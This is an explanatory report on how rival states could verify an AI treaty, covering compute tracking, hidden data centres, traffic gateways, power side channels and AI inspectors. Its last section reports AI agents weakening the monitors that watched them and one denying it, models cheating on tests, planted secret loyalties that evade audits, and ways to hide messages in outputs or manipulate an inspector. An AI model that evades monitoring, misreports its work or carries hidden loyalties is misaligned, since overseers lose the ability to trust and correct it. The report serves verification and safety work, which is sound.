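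The second part resembles the IAEA's material balance, and large totals cause the same difficulty. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.2 million chip-days. A country with a million declared chips has 365 million chip-days a year, so even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, the rest would be enough for three secret runs. Secret training differs from theft at the Rokkasho plant, where plutonium can be removed a few grams at a time, because it normally needs thousands of connected chips working together for weeks. An inspector who looked closely at the right cluster would therefore find much of its time unexplained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that this advantage is shrinking, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

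Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Checking smaller activities would require monitoring ordinary companies and perhaps home computers.

### Are chips like plutonium?

| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A small number of specialised plants | One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips |
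| Signs of large-scale work | Large plants, radioactive particles | Power lines, cooling equipment |
| Civilian use | Mainly nuclear power | Research, business and public services |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed | Falls about threefold a year for the same capability |
| Useful life | Decades or longer | A few years |
| Result | A bomb, which uses up the material | A file that anyone who has it can copy |

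The case for treating chips like fissile material rests mainly on their supply, which depends on a few firms such as TSMC in Taiwan. Only three firms make the fast memory that the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a declared data centre, much as American inspectors watched the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to monitor that too.

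Inspectors could also learn much less from a chip than from plutonium. Plutonium samples from Yongbyon contradicted North Korea's account of its past work, but a chip keeps no lasting record of what it has computed unless someone sets it up to do so. A state can rent chips in another country over the internet, so an inventory of the chips on its own territory would not cover everything it could use.

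The most serious difference between plutonium and compute is that the amount of compute needed for a given level of capability falls over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three each year. If the trend continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

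Daley argues that monitoring has to work while training is still under way, because models are easy to copy. If inspectors discover a secret training run after it ends, the state may already have copies of the model in many places, and taking away the chips would not remove them.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Chip sales give a rough upper limit on what a state could be hiding. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced. If these were all as fast as an H100, they could complete the 10²⁶ run in little more than a day. But a million chips in one place would need about 1,000 megawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, so a state would have to spread them out to hide them.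 Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located buildings holding 15 per cent of the total.

Satellites are good at finding large data centres because removing the chips' heat takes large, visible equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are unusual for a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres look much more like ordinary buildings. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

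The table compares how long sites of different sizes would take to train the same model now and in three years, based on the threefold yearly fall.

| H100 chips | Time needed now | Time needed in three years | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 10 hours | Very large site with major power lines |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 4 days | Unusually heavy cooling for its size |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 6 weeks | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
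| 100 | 32 years | 14 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites would work well for the first year or so of the agreement and much less well by the third. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates assume that no state is trying to hide its sites. If one is, the two researchers cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. States might also build data centers under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that nobody had seriously studied whether other countries could detect them.

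Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. But a cheating government could alter the records, which belong to local power companies, as well as domestic sales records and company registers. These sources help an honest government find private clusters but are weaker evidence about the government itself. To check a government, rivals would need satellites, their own spies, foreign suppliers' sales records, or people who know about the project.

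A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and researchers, and any of them might reveal it in an interview or report it. Suppose that each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent, but with 20 people it is 18 per cent. A state would reduce the chance by choosing loyal people and watching them, though an agreement could encourage reports by offering rewards and asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

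If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for chips made before the agreement, most of which would be obsolete within a few years. This is a strong reason to monitor the factories first, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. But the less compute a dangerous model requires, the more the remaining old chips would matter.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would stop states from building such AI until they could do so safely, which might take decades. An agreement like this has to cover everyone, because it would fail if anyone built the AI in secret.

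The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which some models had already passed by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could examine all the code and data, and would allow only methods on an approved list. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a group small enough to go unmonitored could do little forbidden work.

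Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Taiwan might not be able to sign, so the draft suggests copying the arrangement that already lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

A state could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the agreement's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. No single state can do that under the Chemical Weapons Convention. To make up for this, the draft relies on each power's own intelligence services.

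Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could leak secrets, end the American lead in AI and give governments tools for repression. Inspectors would see code that companies guard closely, and military and intelligence data centres would also be above the 16-chip limit. The draft allows less foreign access to such sensitive sites, but a state would be most likely to hide forbidden work there. On repression, they reply that an uncontrolled race could put far more power in the hands of a few people. If they are right about the race, that is a reason to prefer their plan, but it does not show that the safeguards would work. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

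### Checking limits on research

MIRI's draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make its compute limits useless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help check compliance with research restrictions. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

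Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a cheating state when it tried to use a discovery. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. If all large clusters were monitored, software could search the training code there for unfamiliar methods. This would not catch a state with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

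Inspectors could also monitor the people who do the research. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands have the necessary skills, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. Inspectors could also place resident auditors at AI companies, install monitoring software on employees' computers and use automated tools to review their code. However, AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which would make monitoring people less effective. A scientist's colleagues might notice a disappearance, but a state can copy a program without anyone noticing.

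These measures are more intrusive than counting chips. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Interviews with a rival's best scientists would also be an excellent opportunity to spy and recruit, so a government might reject them even if it had nothing to hide. Whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk and need little new technology.

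### Checking a safety practice

Suppose the US-China agreement also required laboratories to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to correct any problems before release. Inspectors can check a compute limit by adding up a physical quantity, but for a safety test they would first have to make sure that the laboratory had not submitted a weaker model than the one it released. They could do this by comparing hashes of the tested and released models, if they could trust both hashes.

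Verifiers would then have to judge the quality of the tests, because a laboratory could truthfully report that it had tested a model whether it had spent an afternoon or three months doing so. A model that refuses a simple request may comply after a tester has spent weeks rewording it, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot yet reliably show that it lacks one.

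Even a good result might not last, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards, using too little compute to show up in the accounts. If the rule covers how a model behaves after release, inspectors have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart find verification harder still when the rule requires developers to follow a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for its intended use, because researchers do not yet agree on what a sound one would contain.

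Compute is easier to check than danger but is only a rough guide to it. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer a question, without a new training run. A rule about danger would need more intrusive checks. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from chip counts, power readings and activity records, but testing a model's safety requires running it, and the model is among the laboratory's most valuable secrets.

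## How could a rival check a data centre without learning its secrets?

Suppose the United States and China agree on rules for AI, and China wants to check an American data centre. The evidence it needs includes customers' questions, the company's code and the model itself, none of which the company would show to a foreign government. Most proposals therefore keep the evidence inside the building and let only short, agreed messages out. Researchers call the side that has to show compliance (here the American company and its government) the prover, and the side that checks (here China) the verifier.

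### Why neither side trusts the other's chips

The simplest arrangement would be a computer that reads everything in the data centre and reports only whether the centre followed the rules. As with the information barriers designed for warheads, each side would distrust a machine the other had built.

Building it together would not remove the suspicion, because nobody can fully inspect a modern chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya (2026) writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Other researchers have shown that a chip factory can sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical impurities in its transistors, without adding a component or altering the layout, and that even an electron microscope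 would be unlikely to reveal the change.

Each country can be more confident in chips it made itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a gateway in which each side relies on its own processors, and the only parts both must trust contain no electronics. The most important of these parts is an optical splitter. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both and each side receives the same signal. An inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope, and either side can replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

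### From a customer's question to a verdict

The gateway paper covers how to record the traffic, and Cankaya's working paper adds a way to examine the records. Together they would handle a customer's question to a chatbot as follows:

1. The question enters the data centre through the gateway, which is on the only route in or out. Guards, cameras and sensors for radio and sound watch for any other connection.
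2. The chatbot's answer leaves through the gateway in small packets of data. The labels and timing of packets could carry a hidden message, so the gateway fills the free parts of each label with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's.
3. A Chinese device computes a hash of each group of packets and sends China the hash, but not the text. A splitter gives the Americans a copy of everything the device sends. They calculate the same hashes themselves to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
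4. Both sides store the hashes. The Americans also keep the original text and a list of which text belongs to which hash.
5. Days or months later, China picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the originals.
6. The Americans put the originals and the information needed to repeat the work into a sealed facility inside the data centre. It contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set checks that the text produces the stored hash.
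7. Each set runs the model again on the customer's question and compares the result with the recorded answer. Software, possibly including AI, then judges whether the work was allowed.
8. If all the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the facility, and both sides receive a copy.

The hashes commit the Americans to a record before they know which parts of it China will check. If they later supplied a different answer, it would not match the stored hash.

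Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are the hardest kind to trust. Cankaya suggests that each side control an untrusted powerful chip with a small, simple device that it does trust. The device would give the chip the question but withhold the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip could not pass the test by copying that answer.

If an original is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may be faulty. If the three sets of computers disagree with one another, no verdict is released and both sides investigate. A computer that has been tampered with could use such disagreements to send a signal, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many they will tolerate.

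Hashes can also leak information if the hashed text is too short. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each hash covered a single token, China could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip working for a month could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over about 100 packets.

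The Americans would need about 1.3 million terabytes to store a year of output from a data centre with 100,000 chips, if it produced 200 million tokens a second and sent each one separately. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Sending tokens in groups and compressing the records would greatly reduce the storage needed.

### What 3,200 random checks can find

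If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4 per cent. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. But the number of false records that could escape does grow with the total. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, 0.1 per cent is a million answers.

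| Share of records that are false | False answers in a billion | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | almost 100% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.2 million |

Whether a million false answers matter depends on the treaty's rule. Suppose a country has a million chips and hides 0.1 per cent of their work. Over a year it would gain 365,000 chip-days, less than a third of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs, so 3,200 checks would be enough to verify a limit on such runs. But if the treaty forbade using AI to design biological weapons, a thousand answers might do serious harm, and the checks would almost certainly miss them.

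Repeated cheating is riskier. A prover that falsified 0.01 per cent of its records every day would have a 27 per cent chance of being caught on the first day and a 96 per cent chance over ten days. These figures assume that a check always recognises a false record. If a check recognised one only half the time, 3,200 checks would have an 80 per cent chance of exposing the 0.1 per cent fraud.

### When honest computers disagree

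Two computers can get different results from the same calculation because of rounding, even if nobody is cheating. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can change a word in the AI's answer.

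If a verifier ignores small differences between a run and its rerun, a dishonest prover could use them to hide messages in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still be hidden this way. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They consider this by far the largest gap in their design. One solution is to make reruns produce identical results, which requires the prover to record details such as its software version and which questions the chips processed together. The Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that produces repeatable results, apparently with little loss of speed.

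Hardware faults would also cause false alarms. If they made one honest check in 100,000 fail, a data centre running 3,200 checks a day would raise about 12 false alarms a year. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement, but that a cheating state could pass off violations as faults if the verifier dismissed faults too easily. The working paper suggests testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual errors look like. The two sides would also agree on a series of investigations, each revealing more than the last, until they could tell an error from cheating, but nobody has yet written that procedure.

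### Can a power meter reveal hidden work?

The gateway records what enters and leaves the data centre, so it does not directly detect hidden work whose results stay inside. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data, which would leave no room for a hidden program, and then testing whether the machine can return that data. Clearing the working memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and clearing their drives would take hours.

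A rival could also measure a data centre's electricity use, since every calculation uses some. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how well a meter could limit the amount of hidden work. A meter measures total energy, but the verifier wants to know the number of operations. The energy per operation depends on how precisely the chip represents numbers, what the numbers are, where the data sit in memory and what voltage the chip runs at. Because a meter shows none of these, the same reading could come from different numbers of operations, just as a €60 shopping bill could be for 20 items at €3 or 60 items at €1.

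The researchers measured these differences on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. They ran matrix multiplication, the basic calculation in AI, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts. When the researchers added extra calculations to a fixed job, those that needed the least energy used about 0.5 picojoules each.

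They used these measurements to calculate the most hidden work that a power meter might fail to rule out. The worst case is when declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. Even if the verifier knows the number format, this work could use between about 144 and 287 watts. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 41 watts, so up to 184 watts could be going to hidden work. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip does some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind.

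This upper limit assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. The researchers therefore also compared honest runs with runs that hid extra work but used the same total energy. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's declared capacity, so the true maximum for an A100 is between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information about the chip would lower the upper limit:

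| What the verifier knows, added step by step | Most hidden work, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work uses when rerun under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two samples of real AI work | 0.071 |
| That the chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

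The verifier would need to know the chip's clock speed to rerun the work under the same conditions, and no method of observing it from outside is ready to use. Without the clock speed, rerunning would leave the limit at about 1. Even the lowest figure is too high for a verifier to enforce a cap on training with power readings alone. If 0.059 held across a country with a million chips, the unexplained capacity would be enough for about 18 runs of 10²⁶ operations a year. The researchers tested only one chip model, and they read the energy from a counter on the chip itself. An external meter would also pick up cooling and other equipment, which would add to the uncertainty.

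Power use seems to be a better indicator of what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that software could tell training from inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, using five-second recordings of the power drawn by Nvidia's newer H200 chip. When the researchers tried to disguise training, an improved detector still caught it at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the four disguises.

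A detector that learns from known disguises might miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current that an H200 GPU drew during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The detector caught at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings that contained hidden training. It also found all 188 periods of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

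At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with detectors on 100,000 chips would have about 270,000 false alarms a day. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so a verifier could try to filter these out by responding only when many connected chips raise the alarm together. Kimpson tested only a small model on a single chip, so the experiment did not cover this. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the verifier leaves out a kind of permitted work, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But if the prover tampers with the recording, the detector may miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

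### Security features and sealed enclosures

Verifiers could also put the checks inside the AI hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to use. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are among the least developed:

| Method | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
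| Physical inspection | Inspectors examine the machines | Usable now | Takes many people and is not continuous |
| Protected area inside the chip | The chip signs a statement of what it ran | Needs research | Chipmakers designed it for cloud customers, not rival states |
| Guard processor in a sealed enclosure | A second processor checks everything going into and out of the AI chip | Needs research | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
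| Operation counter | The chip records how much work it has done | Needs research | Existing counters were not built to resist tampering |

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have a protected area that can run a program in isolation from the machine's owner and sign a statement about it. The verifier checks the statement using a key built into the chip. The versions that Ansari reviewed did not cover jobs spread over many chips, such as large training runs. China would also have to trust the chip's American designer, and similar features in Intel processors have had repeated security flaws.

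A sealed enclosure would mean trusting a separate, simpler processor. If someone broke in, the enclosure could erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites estimates from leading firms that protection against well-resourced states would take 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari cites a similar estimate for operation counters and adds another four years before enough chips would have them. The total could be up to eight years, and by then China might be making more of its own chips outside any system that depended on Western suppliers.

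Ansari argues that the hardware can be vulnerable to break-ins as long as they leave evidence, as they do with the IAEA's seals. A state could break into a few chips in a laboratory, but would find it very difficult to do this to thousands without leaving evidence. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious danger, because it could affect every chip.

The comparison with seals is imperfect because a state could copy a secretly trained model before anyone found the damaged enclosure. The verifier would have to learn of a break-in quickly for the evidence to be as useful as a broken seal.

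A guard processor could monitor calculations that never leave the data centre, but states would need new equipment and would have to trust it. The gateway could be added to existing data centres, and Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors. Both need physical security, because a hidden cable would bypass the gateway and someone with enough time could open an enclosure.

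### Why training is harder to check

Rerunning a chatbot's answers takes little computing time. If each answer has 1,000 tokens and a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, one chip can rerun 3,200 answers in about 27 minutes. Each answer also has a clear beginning and end, and passes through the gateway.

Training is one long job in which thousands of chips exchange data continuously, and nearly all this traffic stays inside the data centre. A gateway could surround a group of a few hundred chips for inference, but for training it might have to surround the whole cluster, or the verifier would have to tap the much faster connections between the chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether optical splitters would work on those connections. Splitting the light weakens each copy, so the signal might need amplifying. The note recommends starting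 with a demonstration that covers only inference.

A verifier could instead rerun randomly chosen parts of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a system that does this to check scientists' claims. The scientist divides the training into segments and saves the model's state at the start of each one, along with the order of the training data and the result. The scientist then uses a hash to commit to these records before the segments to check are picked at random. For each of those segments, the verifier restores the model's state, repeats the training steps and compares the results.

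Rerunning parts of a large model's training could take a long time. The earlier example, a run that uses 10,000 chips for 116 days, contains 2,784 one-hour segments. A trusted cluster of 100 chips would need about four days to rerun one segment and 125 days to rerun 30, longer than the original training. If a tenth of the segments were misreported, 30 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding one. If only one were misreported, the chance would be about 1 per cent. A single hour could matter if the rule concerned dangerous training data or the removal of safeguards.

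One-minute segments would cut the rerunning time from 125 days to about two, but the prover would have to save the model's state 60 times as often. SciCheck limits storage by randomly choosing segments after each pass through the training data and deleting the rest.

*OVIG* (2026) points out that honest reruns of training can give slightly different results on different chips, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine occasional reruns with quick tests of the model's behaviour during training. Their method can also check whether the training included or excluded particular data. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than in the models a treaty would be likely to cover.

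Even a perfect rerun shows only that the declared training took place. The verifier would still need other checks to find out whether the same chips had also run anything else.

### What exists now

Most of the gateway's components are already on the market. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 specialised devices in Frankfurt to record network traffic with precise timestamps. Researchers at Rice University have built equipment that removes hidden messages from packet labels and timing.

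Nobody has yet combined these parts into the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues describe. Their software simulation of the packet-cleaning step handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data centre connection carries 100,000 megabits a second. They expect specialised hardware to be fast enough, and estimate that a small demonstration would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Security experts would then have to try to break it.

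The sealed facility is also only a design, though developers have tested one of the ideas behind it. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how several parties can inspect the code used for a check. The demonstration did not involve hostile governments trying to sabotage one another's equipment.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It recommends specialised monitoring hardware and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for analysing confidential records. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to evade both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known facilities,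 which inspectors could shut down as a last resort, than about hidden ones, which the gateway does not help find.

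## Could both sides trust an AI inspector?

Cankaya's sealed facility needs software that can read the evidence and judge it. Some judgements, such as whether a laboratory tested a model thoroughly, are too loosely defined for an ordinary program to make. A human expert could make them, but would remember the laboratory's secrets and could pass them on. An AI system could read the evidence and report one agreed finding, and its operators could then erase everything it had read.

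### A model as a trusted third party

Two parties who distrust each other can solve many problems by giving their secrets to someone they both trust. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that an AI model could take that role. Their simplest example is two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. Beforehand they agree on:

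- the model
- the prompt, which asks whether the first number is larger than the second
- the permitted inputs, which are two whole numbers
- the permitted outputs, which are "first" and "second"

Software around the model blocks everything else. Cryptographers can solve this puzzle without a third party, but only if the question is in exact mathematical form. A model can also answer questions in ordinary language about untidy records. In another of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its code. The model can read the code and the database but cannot change anything, and it can answer only yes or no.

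The scheme proposed by Shumailov and colleagues has three requirements. The model must keep no memory of what it reads. Both parties must be able to confirm that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in use. The model must also be good at the task and behave as both parties expect. To prevent it from retaining information, they imagine building the model into a chip, comparing X-ray images of the chip with its blueprint, enclosing it in metal that blocks radio signals, and switching the power off after each use. They concede that current technology meets all three requirements only in part, and that their scheme offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, which rests on mathematical proof.

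### What the first working version did

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built such a system using the protected areas inside an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. In their main test, one party supplied a private document and others asked questions about it. The system had to answer without revealing the names, places and dates that the owner wanted to hide.

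Duddu and He trained the model to resist attempts to extract the hidden details. A second model then checked each answer and rewrote it if it revealed any of them. The hardware signed a statement of which model had run, on which inputs and with what result. They tested this on three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by attacking each one with questions designed to extract the details.

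| Model | Attacks that extracted a secret, without and with protection | Score on the task (out of 1), without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100%, 3% | 0.64, 0.62 |
| gemma-2-9b | 100%, 1% | 0.81, 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59%, 2% | 0.73, 0.71 |

The protection reduced accuracy only slightly here, but gemma's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 in another task, which compared several parties' private lists. The models answered in two to three seconds. Checking an answer added about nine seconds, and rewriting one added another 29. Signing added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time.

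The leakage figures are lower bounds because they exclude any sensitive details that the automatic detection tool missed. Duddu and He also assumed that everyone trusts the chipmakers, and they left out attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or timing. Searching a private database was much slower than reading one document. The system read every record for every batch of questions to hide which records mattered. Duddu and He consider this impractical for more than 100,000 records, and a large training run could produce far more.

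### Did the laboratory run the tests?

Suppose the US-China agreement requires three tests of every new model before release: whether it can help make biological weapons, whether it can break into computer systems, and whether it tries to evade monitoring. China wants to know whether an American laboratory ran them. The training logs would answer the question, but they also record the company's methods, and the questions in the biological test are dangerous in themselves. The inspection could go as follows:

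1. The laboratory delivers its logs, whose hashes it handed over when it made them, to the sealed facility.
2. An ordinary program checks the exact matters: that the tested model's hash matches the released model's, that the tests came before the release, and that the laboratory asked at least the agreed number of questions.
3. The AI inspector reads the rest. It judges whether the questions were of the agreed kind, whether the testers tried seriously to get past the model's refusals, and whether anyone recorded a failure as a pass.
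4. It answers "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to a fixed question: do these logs show that the laboratory ran all three tests as agreed?
5. Both governments receive the answer at the same moment, and the operators cut the power.

An experiment by Shumailov and colleagues shows why the ordinary program should do as much of the checking as possible. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether the points of a network were coloured so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time, but it did better when asked to write a program for the job. Today's models are much more capable, but a short program makes no such mistakes, and both governments can read every line of it.

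An inspector that can answer "cannot tell" does not have to guess when logs are incomplete. Both governments would need to believe five things before a "yes" or "no" could settle the matter.

### Is it the agreed model?

This is the easiest of the five to establish. The facility can compute a hash of the model's file and compare it with the hash of the version both governments approved. Duddu and He's system did this at startup in about a minute and attached the result to every later answer.

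China could object that it has no reason to trust a signature from an American company's chip, so the sealed facility would run the model on several separate sets of computers. Small rounding differences between the computers matter less here because the machines have to agree on one word, not a whole text. Shumailov and colleagues add that full checking is practical only with open models and open software. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the two governments approved it, so it would not reveal a flaw already hidden in the approved version.

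### Could it have a hidden loyalty?

A model might secretly favour the country that trained it, for example by passing that country's laboratories when their logs contain a certain pattern. The most reassuring evidence comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a report from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading commercial models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. But UK AISI describes tests for this kind of misbehaviour as "still nascent", and nobody had deliberately trained those models to betray their users.

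A government could plant a secret loyalty in an AI inspector. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely discovered a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served, and that checking the training data worked better. Auditors for a treaty between two countries would know the likely beneficiaries, but in the study detection rates stayed low even with that knowledge.

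What a model says about its intentions is weak evidence too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which followed up an incident during UK AISI's testing in July 2026, found that six of seven models often took actions that they described, when asked separately, as harmful to real people. The two governments would therefore have to watch how a candidate inspector behaved in realistic inspections.

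### Does it judge correctly?

In the loyalty experiment, Lamerton and Roger used a Claude model, made by Anthropic, to judge whether conversations showed the planted loyalty. Its verdicts matched human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and the other five were false alarms. This is encouraging evidence, but the sample was small and the question was much narrower than whether a laboratory had tested a model thoroughly.

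Governments could measure an AI inspector's errors much more easily than those of a system that looks for secret weapons programmes, because they could create fake violations to test the inspector. Each side could prepare realistic logs with a test removed or failures marked as passes. If the inspector caught all 300 such cases, the governments could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar ones.

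A government that really cheated might use a trick that neither side had thought of, and the inspector might behave differently outside the trial. UK AISI found in 2026 that every model in one set of computer-security tests sometimes tried to cheat. An inspector that took shortcuts could answer "yes" after reading a tenth of the logs. The governments could not rely on the inspector's own account of what it had read. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its AI agents had weakened the safeguards that monitored them and that one had wrongly denied it. A separate program should therefore record which files the inspector opened.

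### Could the laboratory manipulate it?

The laboratory writes the logs, so it could include passages that push the inspector towards "yes". Duddu and He found that training and a second model can block nearly all of a strong set of attacks, even when the attackers know the defences. However, their attackers were trying to extract secrets, so the experiment did not test whether a document could change a verdict.

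A laboratory with its own copy of the inspector model could also practise deceiving it. Suppose only one misleading set of logs in 10,000 fools the inspector, which would be an excellent result in a trial. The laboratory could try 50,000 versions in private, with a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and submit only that one. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason to be wary of open models, although open models are the easiest to verify.

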